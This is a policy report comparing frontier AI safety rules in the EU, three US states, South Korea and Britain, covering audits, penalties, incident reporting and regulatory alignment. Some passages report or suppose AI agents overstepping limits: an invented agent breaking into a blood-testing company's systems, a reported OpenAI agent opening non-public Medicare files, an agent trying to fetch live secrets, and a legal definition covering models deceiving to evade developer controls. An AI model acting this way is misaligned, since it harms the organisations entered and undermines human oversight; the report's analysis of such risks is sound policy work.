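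Illinois instead requires annual compliance audits from 2028. A large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has followed the Act's framework and transparency rules, and to assess its internal controls. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It is still fairly unclear who is qualified to do these audits.

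An Illinois auditor could give a clean report to a company that faithfully follows a weak framework, since the state sets no level of acceptable risk. An EU evaluator could find a model safe without learning whether the company had kept its promises about governance. So neither report can replace the other. California and New York require neither check, and only ask a large developer to explain how it uses third parties and state how far they took part in assessing a model.

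AISI tests models, so its work is closer to the EU evaluation than to the Illinois audit. A developer can already mention an AISI test in its California transparency report. The AI Office would decide whether the same test counts as an independent external evaluation under the Code.

### Security, whistleblowers and penalties

The states set no minimum level of model security, but a large developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and then do what it has described. The Code goes further. Signatories must name the kinds of attacker they intend to keep out and adopt security measures that meet that goal. A company that has done this for the EU can reuse the public part for the states.

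California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has the same protections and also bans retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of the Act in good faith. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final text leaves out whistleblower protections, so staff there depend on the state's general employment law.

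The EU has a general directive on whistleblowers. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety, but there is no whistleblower rule specific to AI. The American provisions don't mention staff abroad, so they may not protect a safety researcher in a developer's London office.

Penalties vary widely. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU bases its fines on turnover, so they can be much higher. In South Korea, the ministry must first order a company that breaches the safety duties to fix the problem, and can impose the Act's small fine only if the company disobeys.

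### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024. Four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company would set thresholds in the framework at which severe risks became intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy any model it could not keep below those thresholds.

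Signatories also agreed to consider outside evaluations, including those by their "home governments", which for an American company means the US government. The commitments therefore did not guarantee AISI access to every signatory's models, and AISI has had to agree access with companies separately.

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies had published the framework they promised. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu were among the eight that had not. Publishing is also the easiest promise to check. AI Frontiers observed that companies provided model cards inconsistently and that many of the cards omitted safety evaluations. California's legislators came to a similar conclusion in the findings at the start of SB 53. They credited major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice, but added that not all of these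 developers report consistently or sufficiently.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how little a government can do about a voluntary promise. Google made the model publicly available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments contain no deadline for a model card and no way to settle such a disagreement, so no one was required to take further action.

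The same conduct would raise a legal question under SB 53, which requires a developer to publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Google had labelled the early version experimental, and a company in that position might argue that it had released the model mainly for evaluation, which the law does not treat as deployment. That argument looks weak for a product open to the general public, and California's attorney general could at least sue the company.

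Much of the Seoul text has close counterparts in the later rules. Thresholds, mitigations, governance and outside assessment are among the states' ten topics. The Code's requirement to explain how governments influence release decisions resembles a Seoul promise to explain the role of outside actors in risk assessment. It is hard to say how much of this the summit caused, because some developers had published frameworks before it, and the phrase "unreleased model weights", which appears in SB 53, goes back at least to companies' July 2023 commitments to the White House.

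The Code includes a version of the promise to stop. Its signatories may proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, although they set the criteria themselves. The states left the promise out. They require a large developer to follow its published framework, so it has to hold back a dangerous model only if the framework commits it to doing so.

Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, a voluntary promise to a British institute can, on a plain reading of the law, become enforceable in California. If a developer writes in its Californian framework that AISI will test each new model before release, and then releases one without the test, it has breached the framework and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. No reported case has addressed this reading, and a careful company will write that AISI "may" test its models rather than that it "will". The company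 can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even so, British officials who negotiate access could reasonably ask for the promise to appear in the framework.

### The regimes side by side

The table shows the position at the end of November 2026. For the three states, the duties are those of large developers.

| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | South Korea: AI Basic Act | United Kingdom |
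|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 22 January 2026 | Voluntary since May 2024 |
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | 10^26, plus other tests | No threshold |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None for safety duties | None |
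| Safety framework | Full text to AI Office; summary published where necessary | Published | Published | Published from 2028 | No duty to publish | Promised by Seoul signatories |
| Risk assessment | Four steps before release | Own method; summary published | Own method; summary published | Own method; machine-readable summary | Throughout the model's life; results to ministry | Promised, by own method |
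| Outside check | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Disclosure of any evaluators' role | Disclosure of any evaluators' role | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | None required | AISI tests by consent |
| Model security | Measures that meet a stated security goal | Describe and follow own practices | Describe and follow own practices | Describe and follow own practices | No specific rule on weights | Promised investment in security |
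| Whistleblowers | General EU directive | Specific protection for safety staff | General state law | Specific protection for safety staff; wider ban on retaliation | No rule specific to AI | General employment law |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won | None |

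The EU column assumes that the company has signed the Code.

### One developer in six places

A hypothetical American developer has annual revenue of $2 billion and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It offers the model in all six places and has signed both the EU Code and the Seoul commitments. The model's training compute is 30 times the EU threshold and three times the American one, and the company's revenue is four times the threshold for a large developer.

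- **European Union.** The company must notify the Commission, complete the four-step assessment, arrange independent evaluation unless an exception applies, and give the AI Office its framework and a report on the model. Its maximum fine is $60 million, since 3% of its revenue is well above €15 million.
- **California.** It must publish a framework and a transparency report, send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from internal use (every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule), and run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff.
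- **New York.** From 1 January 2027 it needs much the same documents, and it may not operate the model in the state without a current disclosure statement.
- **Illinois.** The disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from 1 January 2027. The framework and the first audit follow in 2028.
- **South Korea.** If the model also meets the decree's other tests, the company must manage risks and report to the ministry. Its revenue exceeds 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), so it also needs a local representative if it has no office in the country.
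- **United Kingdom.** No statute binds it specifically as a frontier developer. It has its Seoul promises and whatever it agrees with AISI, while laws such as data protection apply as they would to any other company.

A company can use a single framework to comply with the rules of the EU and the three states and to fulfil the Seoul promise to publish. It would give the AI Office the full version and put a redacted one on its website. The model report can also serve more than one regime, because all three states accept the required information as part of a larger document such as a system card. One summary of internal-use risks should satisfy the three state regulators. The ownership statements for New York and Illinois are nearly identical, but the company has to file them separately.

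The Illinois audit report has no equivalent elsewhere. It could still interest a British official because it would give an outsider's account of whether the company follows its framework, and the redacted version will be public.

Using one master document creates a legal risk. The states can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so any extra promise the company makes for the EU becomes enforceable in America if it is in the same published document. A cautious company might keep a common core and put its EU commitments in an annex that it does not adopt as part of its state framework. This would take more drafting, and British readers would see less of what the company has promised.

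The fines also affect which regime's rules the company will put first. A single violation could cost it 0.05% of its annual revenue in California and 3% in the EU. The maximum Korean fine, about $20,000, is 0.001% of that revenue. A developer short of staff will probably work on EU compliance first, even if another regime has better safety rules.

### True conflicts and extra work

Two rules conflict only when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. Differences in thresholds, timetables and incident deadlines don't create a conflict, because a company can apply the lowest threshold, work to the earliest date and meet the shortest deadline. On timetables, for example, the Code calls for the framework to be settled at least two weeks before a model goes on the EU market, while California accepts a transparency report on the day of release.

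California requires publication and the EU requires confidential disclosure, but a developer can comply with both because US state laws let it redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

A conflict could arise if American law barred the company from sending the AI Office something it was entitled to see. A framework is unlikely to cause this problem because it describes processes at a high level. Detailed results from tests for biological or nuclear weapons capabilities are more likely to. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, but it makes no such exception for foreign law.

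Britain has no binding rule on frontier developers, so no such rule can conflict with the five foreign regimes. The closest thing to a conflict would come from the confidentiality terms that a developer might accept when it gives AISI access to a model.

California forbids developers to sign contracts that prevent safety staff from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger. If an agreement with AISI required a developer to stop its staff from disclosing a test result to anyone, and the result showed such a danger, the developer would break Californian law by enforcing the agreement and might already have broken it by signing. Illinois has the same prohibition. It also requires that auditors have access to all the materials they reasonably need, which might include an AISI report.

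Both problems are easy to avoid. An agreement with AISI can exempt disclosures that the law protects. It can also allow auditors to read AISI's report under security controls. Illinois lets developers insist on confidentiality and on review at the company's premises. AISI's agreements may already have such exceptions, but their terms are mostly private.

A future British statute would be most likely to conflict with these foreign laws if it restricted disclosure, because a British order to keep a test result secret could clash with a foreign duty to reveal it. A power to delay a release would not by itself put a developer in breach, since none of the foreign laws obliges a company to release a model. Drafters should therefore be more careful with secrecy clauses than with demanding tests, which mostly add work.

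### When one government accepts another's rules

Three of these laws contain a clause that allows compliance with US federal rules, but not with any other government's rules, to count as compliance with the law itself.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose standards for incident reporting are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, the state treats it as complying with the section on incident reporting for as long as it meets that standard. If it then falls short of the federal standard, it also violates Californian law. This arrangement applies only to incident reporting and does not replace the framework or the transparency report.

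New York has a similar clause, but a developer that uses it must send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. The state gives up its own standard but still receives the information. This would be a sensible model for Britain if it ever accepted foreign incident reports.

The Illinois version, titled "Interoperability", is much broader. A developer that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets the standard. To qualify, the federal measure must match the state's incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least as demanding as those in Illinois. The Act requires the state agency to designate at least one such measure, which is odd because Congress has passed none.

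These clauses are a limited form of the fifth rung on the earlier ladder, where one government accepts another's rules as equivalent. A British law could not qualify under them, however closely it matched the state's requirements, because a state regulator may designate only federal measures.

The EU Code gives developers several ways to use British evidence in an EU file, though none makes a British assessment equivalent to an EU one. Samwald and colleagues write that signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions. Developers can also reuse parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate. Signatories must take account of relevant information from bodies such as the international network of AI safety institutes, to which AISI belongs, if the AI Office has endorsed those bodies for that purpose.

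A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would go further than any of the enacted state laws. It would shield developers from liability for certain critical harms if they did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU Code or by signing a testing agreement with a US federal agency. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's substantially similar framework.

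The bill is a rare example of American legislators proposing to give legal effect to a foreign AI safety code. It is also a warning about how recognition can be used, because developers that follow the EU's rules would gain protection from lawsuits in Illinois. They would gain nothing under the bill from an agreement with AISI. The drafters could name the EU Code because it is a published text with defined requirements, and Britain has no equivalent.

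## Reporting one incident to several governments

A single AI failure can oblige several organisations to report to several governments. In an invented example, a large American developer finds at 09:00 on a Monday that an AI agent it was testing has got into the systems of a company that analyses blood samples for hospitals in Britain, Germany and California. The agent has halted the company's work and exposed patient records. The developer tells the company at 11:00, and the company tells the hospitals at 14:00.

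Hospitals have already suffered this kind of disruption. A cyber attack on a supplier to NHS hospitals in London led them to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, the UK government said in its policy statement on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (the Cyber Bill).

The example assumes that the Cyber Bill and New York's RAISE Act are both in force, but neither was at the end of November 2026. The House of Lords was due to consider the Cyber Bill again on 7 December, and one industry expert quoted in SC Media UK's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* did not expect the bill's duties to apply fully until 2028–2029.

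### Who owes each report

Ten authorities could be due a report, but the developer would owe only three of them, none in Britain.

| Rule | Who reports | Recipient | Trigger | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Bill | Blood-testing company, if designated; hospitals | Sector regulator and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Significant incident, including one that could have caused harm | First the organisation, service and incident; then nature and impact |
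| EU cyber security directive (NIS2), in Germany | Company and hospitals, if covered | Federal Office for Information Security | Severe disruption or considerable damage, actual or possible | Early warning; then severity; finally the cause |
| UK and EU data protection law | Hospitals | ICO; German data protection authorities | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Nature, rough numbers, contact, consequences, response |
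| EU Code of Practice | Developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Model's involvement in a serious incident | Harm, chain of events, model, cause, response |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | Date, why it qualifies, plain description, whether internal use was involved |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Office within the state's financial regulator | Critical safety incident | Much the same as California |
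| US health privacy law | Californian hospitals | Federal health department; state public health department | Unauthorised access to patient records | What happened, data involved, response |

British rules currently give an essential service 72 hours to report an incident, and only incidents with an actual adverse effect must be reported, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament*. The Cyber Bill would add incidents "capable of" having an adverse effect. It would also require a short notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that both the regulator and the NCSC, the government's cyber security agency, would receive notifications.

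The blood-testing company would come under the Cyber Bill only if a regulator designated it a critical supplier. Otherwise, only the hospitals would have to report. Designation is quite likely, because the government gives NHS diagnostics providers as an example of such suppliers, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. A UK government factsheet says that designated suppliers would face mandatory cyber requirements, and the timeline below assumes that these include the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines.

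NIS2 has no separate category for critical suppliers, as Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* points out. In Germany, the company is therefore covered only if it qualifies in its own right. A laboratory that tests patients' blood is probably covered as a healthcare provider, but a firm that delivers the hospitals' linen probably is not.

The same comparison seems too broad in saying that Britain does not require organisations to notify customers after an incident. Business Quarter and Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) both describe such a duty for data centres and for providers of digital or managed services. The blood-testing company is none of these, but data protection law requires it to tell the hospitals about the breach without undue delay, because it handles patient records on their behalf.

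Data protection law puts the duty to notify the regulator on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here, the hospitals are the controllers. If the agent copied records to the developer's servers, the developer might also count as a controller and have to notify the regulator itself.

### Does the developer owe Britain anything?

The Cyber Bill's reporting duties apply to operators of essential services and some of their suppliers. In October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that even stronger incident reporting "might only apply to the 'victims'" rather than to AI companies, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

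A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI. Miller writes in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. This may help an investigation, but the power is useful only once the government knows about the incident. Miller adds that when an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

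Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the Cyber Bill could reach developers by another route, because a developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company uses its AI model. Even if that reading is right, it would not apply here, because the developer supplied nothing to the blood-testing company whose systems the agent entered without permission.

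### When each report is due

All times are British, and a deadline set in days falls on the day shown.

| Due | Report | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | Developer to an appropriate US authority, under SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Company's first notices in Britain and Germany | Incident is significant |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Hospitals' first notices in Britain and Germany | Significant effect on their own services |
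| Wednesday | Developer to the AI Office | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 09:00 | Developer to New York | Critical safety incident |
| Thursday 11:00 | Company's fuller reports in Britain and Germany | As for its first notices |
| Thursday 14:00 | Hospitals' fuller cyber reports, and their data protection notices | Each duty has its own trigger |
| Saturday | Developer to the AI Office | Serious cyber security breach |
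| Thursday of week 2 | Developer to the AI Office | A patient has died |
| Tuesday of week 3 | Developer to the AI Office | Serious harm to health, or breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights |
| Tuesday of week 3 | Developer to California | Critical safety incident |
| Monday of week 4 | Californian hospitals to the state health department | Patient records exposed |
| Day 60 | Californian hospitals to the federal health department | At least 500 patients affected |

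European rules also call for follow-up reports. Germany expects a final report within a month of the 72-hour notification. Under the EU Code, the developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The company's deadlines run from 11:00, when it learned of the incident, and the hospitals' run from 14:00. If the developer had waited a week before telling the company, the British cyber and data protection deadlines would all have been a week later, and neither the company nor the hospitals would have missed one.

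The longer deadlines don't necessarily help the developer either. It may not know on Monday whether a delayed blood test has injured anyone. If it assumes nobody was hurt and a hospital reports an injury on Friday, it may then have to report to New York, which could ask why it didn't investigate sooner.

### Where the definitions disagree

Under the AI Act, an event is a serious incident if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's timetable also covers serious cyber security breaches. A laboratory that reopens on Wednesday has probably not suffered irreversible disruption, so the two-day deadline may not apply, but the five-day deadline for a cyber breach probably does.

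California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

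New York's definition is very similar. Small changes to the facts therefore alter who hears about the incident.

| What happened | UK Cyber Bill | Data protection law | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent entered the company's systems but disrupted nothing and saw no patient data | Yes, if it could have caused significant harm | No | Possibly, as a cyber breach | No, unless the deception rule applies |
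| Agent stopped the laboratory and exposed records, but nobody was hurt | Yes | Yes | Probably, within five days | Probably not |
| A delayed test also injured a patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer had lost control of the model |

In the second case, described at the start of this section, an American developer would probably have to report the incident to the EU but not to the Californian government, even though some of the affected hospitals are in California. A British official who relied on Californian reports for warning of dangerous agents would miss the incident.

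Near misses are a more general gap in reporting. Miller's company found that one of its own AI agents had tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems before defences stopped it. Under the Cyber Bill, he writes, a company would report such an event voluntarily, if at all. The wider "capable of" test would not change this, because it covers incidents that could have done serious damage, and his agent caused no incident. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government said in October that it would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, but it had not settled the details.

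### How far one report can go

The British and German cyber reports have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, so the company could write one account of the facts and translate it. UK and EU data protection law also require notices to contain the same information, since the UK law began as a copy of the EU's. But notifying the ICO does not count as notifying a German authority, so the hospitals still have to file separately.

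The order in which a developer writes its own reports matters. A report written for New York by Thursday should need little change for California, which allows 15 days. A developer that worked to California's deadline first would be 12 days late in New York. A full report under the EU Code would also supply the date and description that California requires, so the developer would only have to add why the event qualified and whether it involved internal use. A minimal Californian report would be much less useful for the EU, because it need not cover the victims, the cause or the company's response.

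A shared filing system can save work even where the laws differ. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to use a Single Reporting Platform to report serious security incidents affecting their products and flaws that attackers are exploiting. The first two deadlines are again 24 and 72 hours. If the agent had exploited a flaw in the laboratory's software, the software's manufacturer might also have had to report it through the platform.

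In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including NIS2 and data protection law. It also proposed giving organisations 96 hours to report a data breach. If the EU adopts that change and Britain keeps its current deadline, the two will no longer match.

The OECD has tried to standardise what incident reports contain. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 items that an AI incident report can include, such as what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it and what task the system was performing. Governments can choose to adopt the list without changing their own laws. The framework doesn't require anyone to report an incident, and it sets no deadline for reports.

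The OECD's definition of an AI incident is close to the AI Act's but broader, because it includes any disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not it is serious and irreversible. The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which gives governments a category for near misses. If Britain used both terms and the 29 items for its own reports, those reports would give most foreign authorities the facts they need. Each authority would still have to decide whether its own law required a report.

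### How governments may pass reports on

Alternatively, the first government to receive a report could inform the others. The Cyber Bill would govern how far British authorities could share the reports they receive. In June 2026 the government's majority in the Commons defeated an amendment that would have stopped authorities sharing information for some foreign prosecutions in countries that could not guarantee a fair trial, by 246 votes to 162, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

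By October ministers had accepted some limits. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government would restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That makes 35 countries besides Britain. This is one trade publication's account, and Parliament could still change the text, so anyone relying on it should check the final Act.

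Germany and the US are on the list, so the limit would not affect the invented case. It would matter if the laboratory also served a hospital in Tokyo or Singapore. Japan and South Korea work with AISI through the international network of safety institutes but are not on the list. Caution is reasonable because an early incident report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, but a fixed list is a crude way to protect that information. Ministers could instead allow a short warning to any affected country and share the technical details only with the 35 on the list. The limit would not stop the laboratory from warning its foreign customers.

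Foreign governments may find it harder to share reports with Britain. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass an incident report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that adequately protects confidentiality. AISI is not a regulator, so a British request might have to come from another body.

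Britain can avoid much of this by asking the developer directly. As part of its testing agreements, AISI could ask for a copy of every incident report when the developer sends it to the EU, California or New York, much as New York does with reports to federal authorities. Sending a copy would take the developer almost no effort, though Britain would receive only what another government had required.

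### The Australian Medicare portal

A 2026 incident tested these arrangements. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* described the access as unauthorised. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

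The notice therefore came between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on which day in August that was. Even 10 days is well outside the 24-hour, 72-hour and five-day limits in the timeline. The notice would meet a 15-day limit only if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August.

Probably none of those deadlines required OpenAI to tell Australia, though. California's law would probably not have applied without an injury, and any report under it would have gone to California. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU Code's five-day rule is more likely to have applied, because OpenAI has signed the Code and the event could count as a serious cyber breach, but that report would have gone to the AI Office. Australia's data breach law puts the duty on the organisation that holds the personal information, but the agency in charge of the portal could not report an intrusion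 it didn't know about.

Britain would have had the same problem. If a British department had run a similar portal, neither the department nor OpenAI would have had to report the incident under the Cyber Bill, which does not yet cover government services as such. Data protection law would have applied only if the files contained personal data. The Prime Minister's Office has promised only an amendment committing ministers to review whether the Bill should cover government services.

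These rules do not require the developer to tell the victim. Britain could require any developer that learns its model has entered another organisation's system without permission to notify that organisation and the NCSC within 24 hours. The notice could be as short as the first one required under the Cyber Bill. This duty would be unlikely to conflict with the foreign laws in the table, and the victim's own reporting deadlines would start running much sooner.

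One can fairly object that early notices are often wrong, and that a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look too hard. Letting the developer send a short notice and correct it later deals reasonably well with the first objection. The second is harder to answer, because at least a month passed in the Medicare case before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. A deadline that runs from discovery cannot shorten that delay, so the rules would also need to require developers to monitor their agents and keep records of what they do.

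## Choosing which foreign regime to align with

Britain would have to write a duty to report runaway agents largely from scratch. For safety frameworks, risk assessments and model evaluations, other governments have already written detailed rules, and ministers can decide whose to follow. They could keep British rules close to the EU's, which many exporters must meet anyway. They could stay close to the United States, where companies build most frontier models. Or they could keep the present course, in which British sector regulators go their own way and change direction quickly when the technology does. (The international compact that Burnham wants would be a fourth course.)

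Supporters of each option sometimes promise benefits that depend on a foreign government's cooperation, but Britain cannot secure a government's cooperation just by copying its rules.

### The case for staying close to the EU

British exporters and American developers that sell in the EU already do the work the AI Act requires. If Britain asked for the same documents, these companies would need to do little more than send another copy. Britain would also get detailed rules without spending years drafting them, which is attractive for a government that has not produced the AI bill it promised in 2024.

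In *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025), Chatham House expected that Britain would eventually have to leave its "goldilocks zone" between the EU and the US and choose clearly between them on both trade and technology. It noted that the EU is Britain's closest neighbour and largest trading partner. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, puts UK-EU trade in digitally deliverable services at over $350 billion, but it has used that figure to argue for cooperation and market access, not for a British copy of the EU's AI Act.

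Copying the EU AI Act would not give British exporters any more access to the EU market, although they could use one set of internal procedures for both places. Foreign developers and British regulators would gain more, because the developers would avoid a second set of requirements and the regulators would receive documents they could use.

Copying the AI Act would also not remove the barrier that worries techUK most. The EU is considering a Cloud and AI Development Act that would favour European suppliers in some public contracts. If it passes, a British supplier could meet every safety requirement and still lose a contract because it is British. techUK estimates that British firms could miss out on about £20 billion of contracts, according to ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*. However, the law is still a proposal, and the estimate comes from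 an association whose members would lose the business.

Britain would also have no vote on changes to the rules it copied. The EU postponed its high-risk requirements days before they were due to start. If Britain had copied the original date into law, companies there would have had to comply 16 months before their European competitors faced the first of the same duties.

### What the reset with the EU covers

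Since 2025 the British government has been trying to repair its relationship with the EU, an effort usually called the reset. The two sides held their first summit in May 2025 and their second in Brussels on 20 November 2026, where the leaders agreed the *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (Council of the European Union, 2026).

The EU-UK reset touches AI only lightly. The two sides plan to launch a Digital Partnership early in 2027, in areas that "could cover" AI security and safety, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*. That wording leaves both sides free to drop the subject. ITPro reported that the leaders also want to cooperate while "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", so the partnership should not be read as a promise to adopt the AI Act.

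The leaders went further on other subjects. Britain has agreed to follow EU food safety rules as they change, in exchange for easier trade. On supply chains, Britain said it would ensure "outcomes consistent with the relevant EU measures" wherever the two sides agree to cooperate, and the areas listed include emerging technologies. That promise might eventually affect purchases of chips or other AI hardware, but it concerns security of supply rather than model safety.

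Peter Kyle, then business secretary, had suggested a different template in June, a UK-EU technology partnership like the one Britain had signed with the US (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). The US agreement is not legally binding, so a close copy would give a British company nothing to rely on before the European Commission.

Northern Ireland follows many EU rules on goods under the Windsor Framework, part of the Brexit settlement, so that the land border with Ireland can stay open. British and EU officials have been discussing what the AI Act means for that arrangement, and agreed to "work towards a conclusion at pace", according to a UK government press release. If some of the Act's rules on AI inside products came to apply in Northern Ireland, a manufacturer could have EU duties there that it did not have in Great Britain. Anyone drafting a British measure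 on AI in machinery or medical devices should check Northern Ireland's position separately.

### Have European rules delayed AI models?

Opponents of EU alignment fear that developers will hold back their best models from places with demanding rules. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and records whether each one reached the EU and UK as soon as it reached the US.

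| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the model then ranked most capable | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

The difference between 11% and 7% of 375 releases is about 15 releases over eight years, or roughly two a year. Even the 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus affected only the web version, and European developers could build applications on the model from the same day as American ones. Delays have also become rarer. Among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, GovAI found none that a company delayed or withheld in either place. Some companies did limit certain models to selected organisations in that period, but GovAI treats those cases separately.

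The researchers then looked for the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays they found. They tentatively named regulation as the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 (82%). In another nine, the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. GovAI's summary gives no main cause for the remaining three. The researchers probably counted EU and UK delays separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to nearly 68, so a model that arrived late in both places would count twice.

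Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more problems than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. GovAI's technical reports do not go through formal peer review. The researchers inferred the causes of the delays from public sources, and companies have an incentive to blame regulators for delays partly caused by their own slow preparation. All four companies are American, so the figures are weak evidence about Chinese or European developers. The percentages also don't measure how long each delay lasted or how much anyone missed the model.

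The largest gap in the evidence concerns the AI Act, whose duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the data ended. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, and *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers later. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about European data protection law, but very weak evidence about the AI Act rules that a British frontier law would most likely copy.

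GovAI's comparison between the EU and Britain is more useful for choosing which regime to align with. Their data protection laws are very similar, yet companies delayed more models in the EU. The researchers think this is probably because the EU enforces its law more aggressively and has been slower to issue guidance on how it applies to training and using language models.

Meta's use of public posts to train its models is an example. In June 2024 the company paused its plans in Britain and the EU after regulators raised concerns. It resumed them in Britain that September, after talks with the ICO, but not in the EU until the following spring.

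If GovAI is right, Britain could copy an EU text without copying the EU's delays, as long as British regulators explained early what they expected. Likewise, a different British text could still delay releases if nobody explained it. GovAI's explanation for the delays isn't certain, because companies may also find it easier to launch in one English-speaking country than in 27 member states with many languages.

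In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute reports that John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, asked policymakers to treat delays as one factor in designing AI rules. This modest request fits the strength of the evidence.

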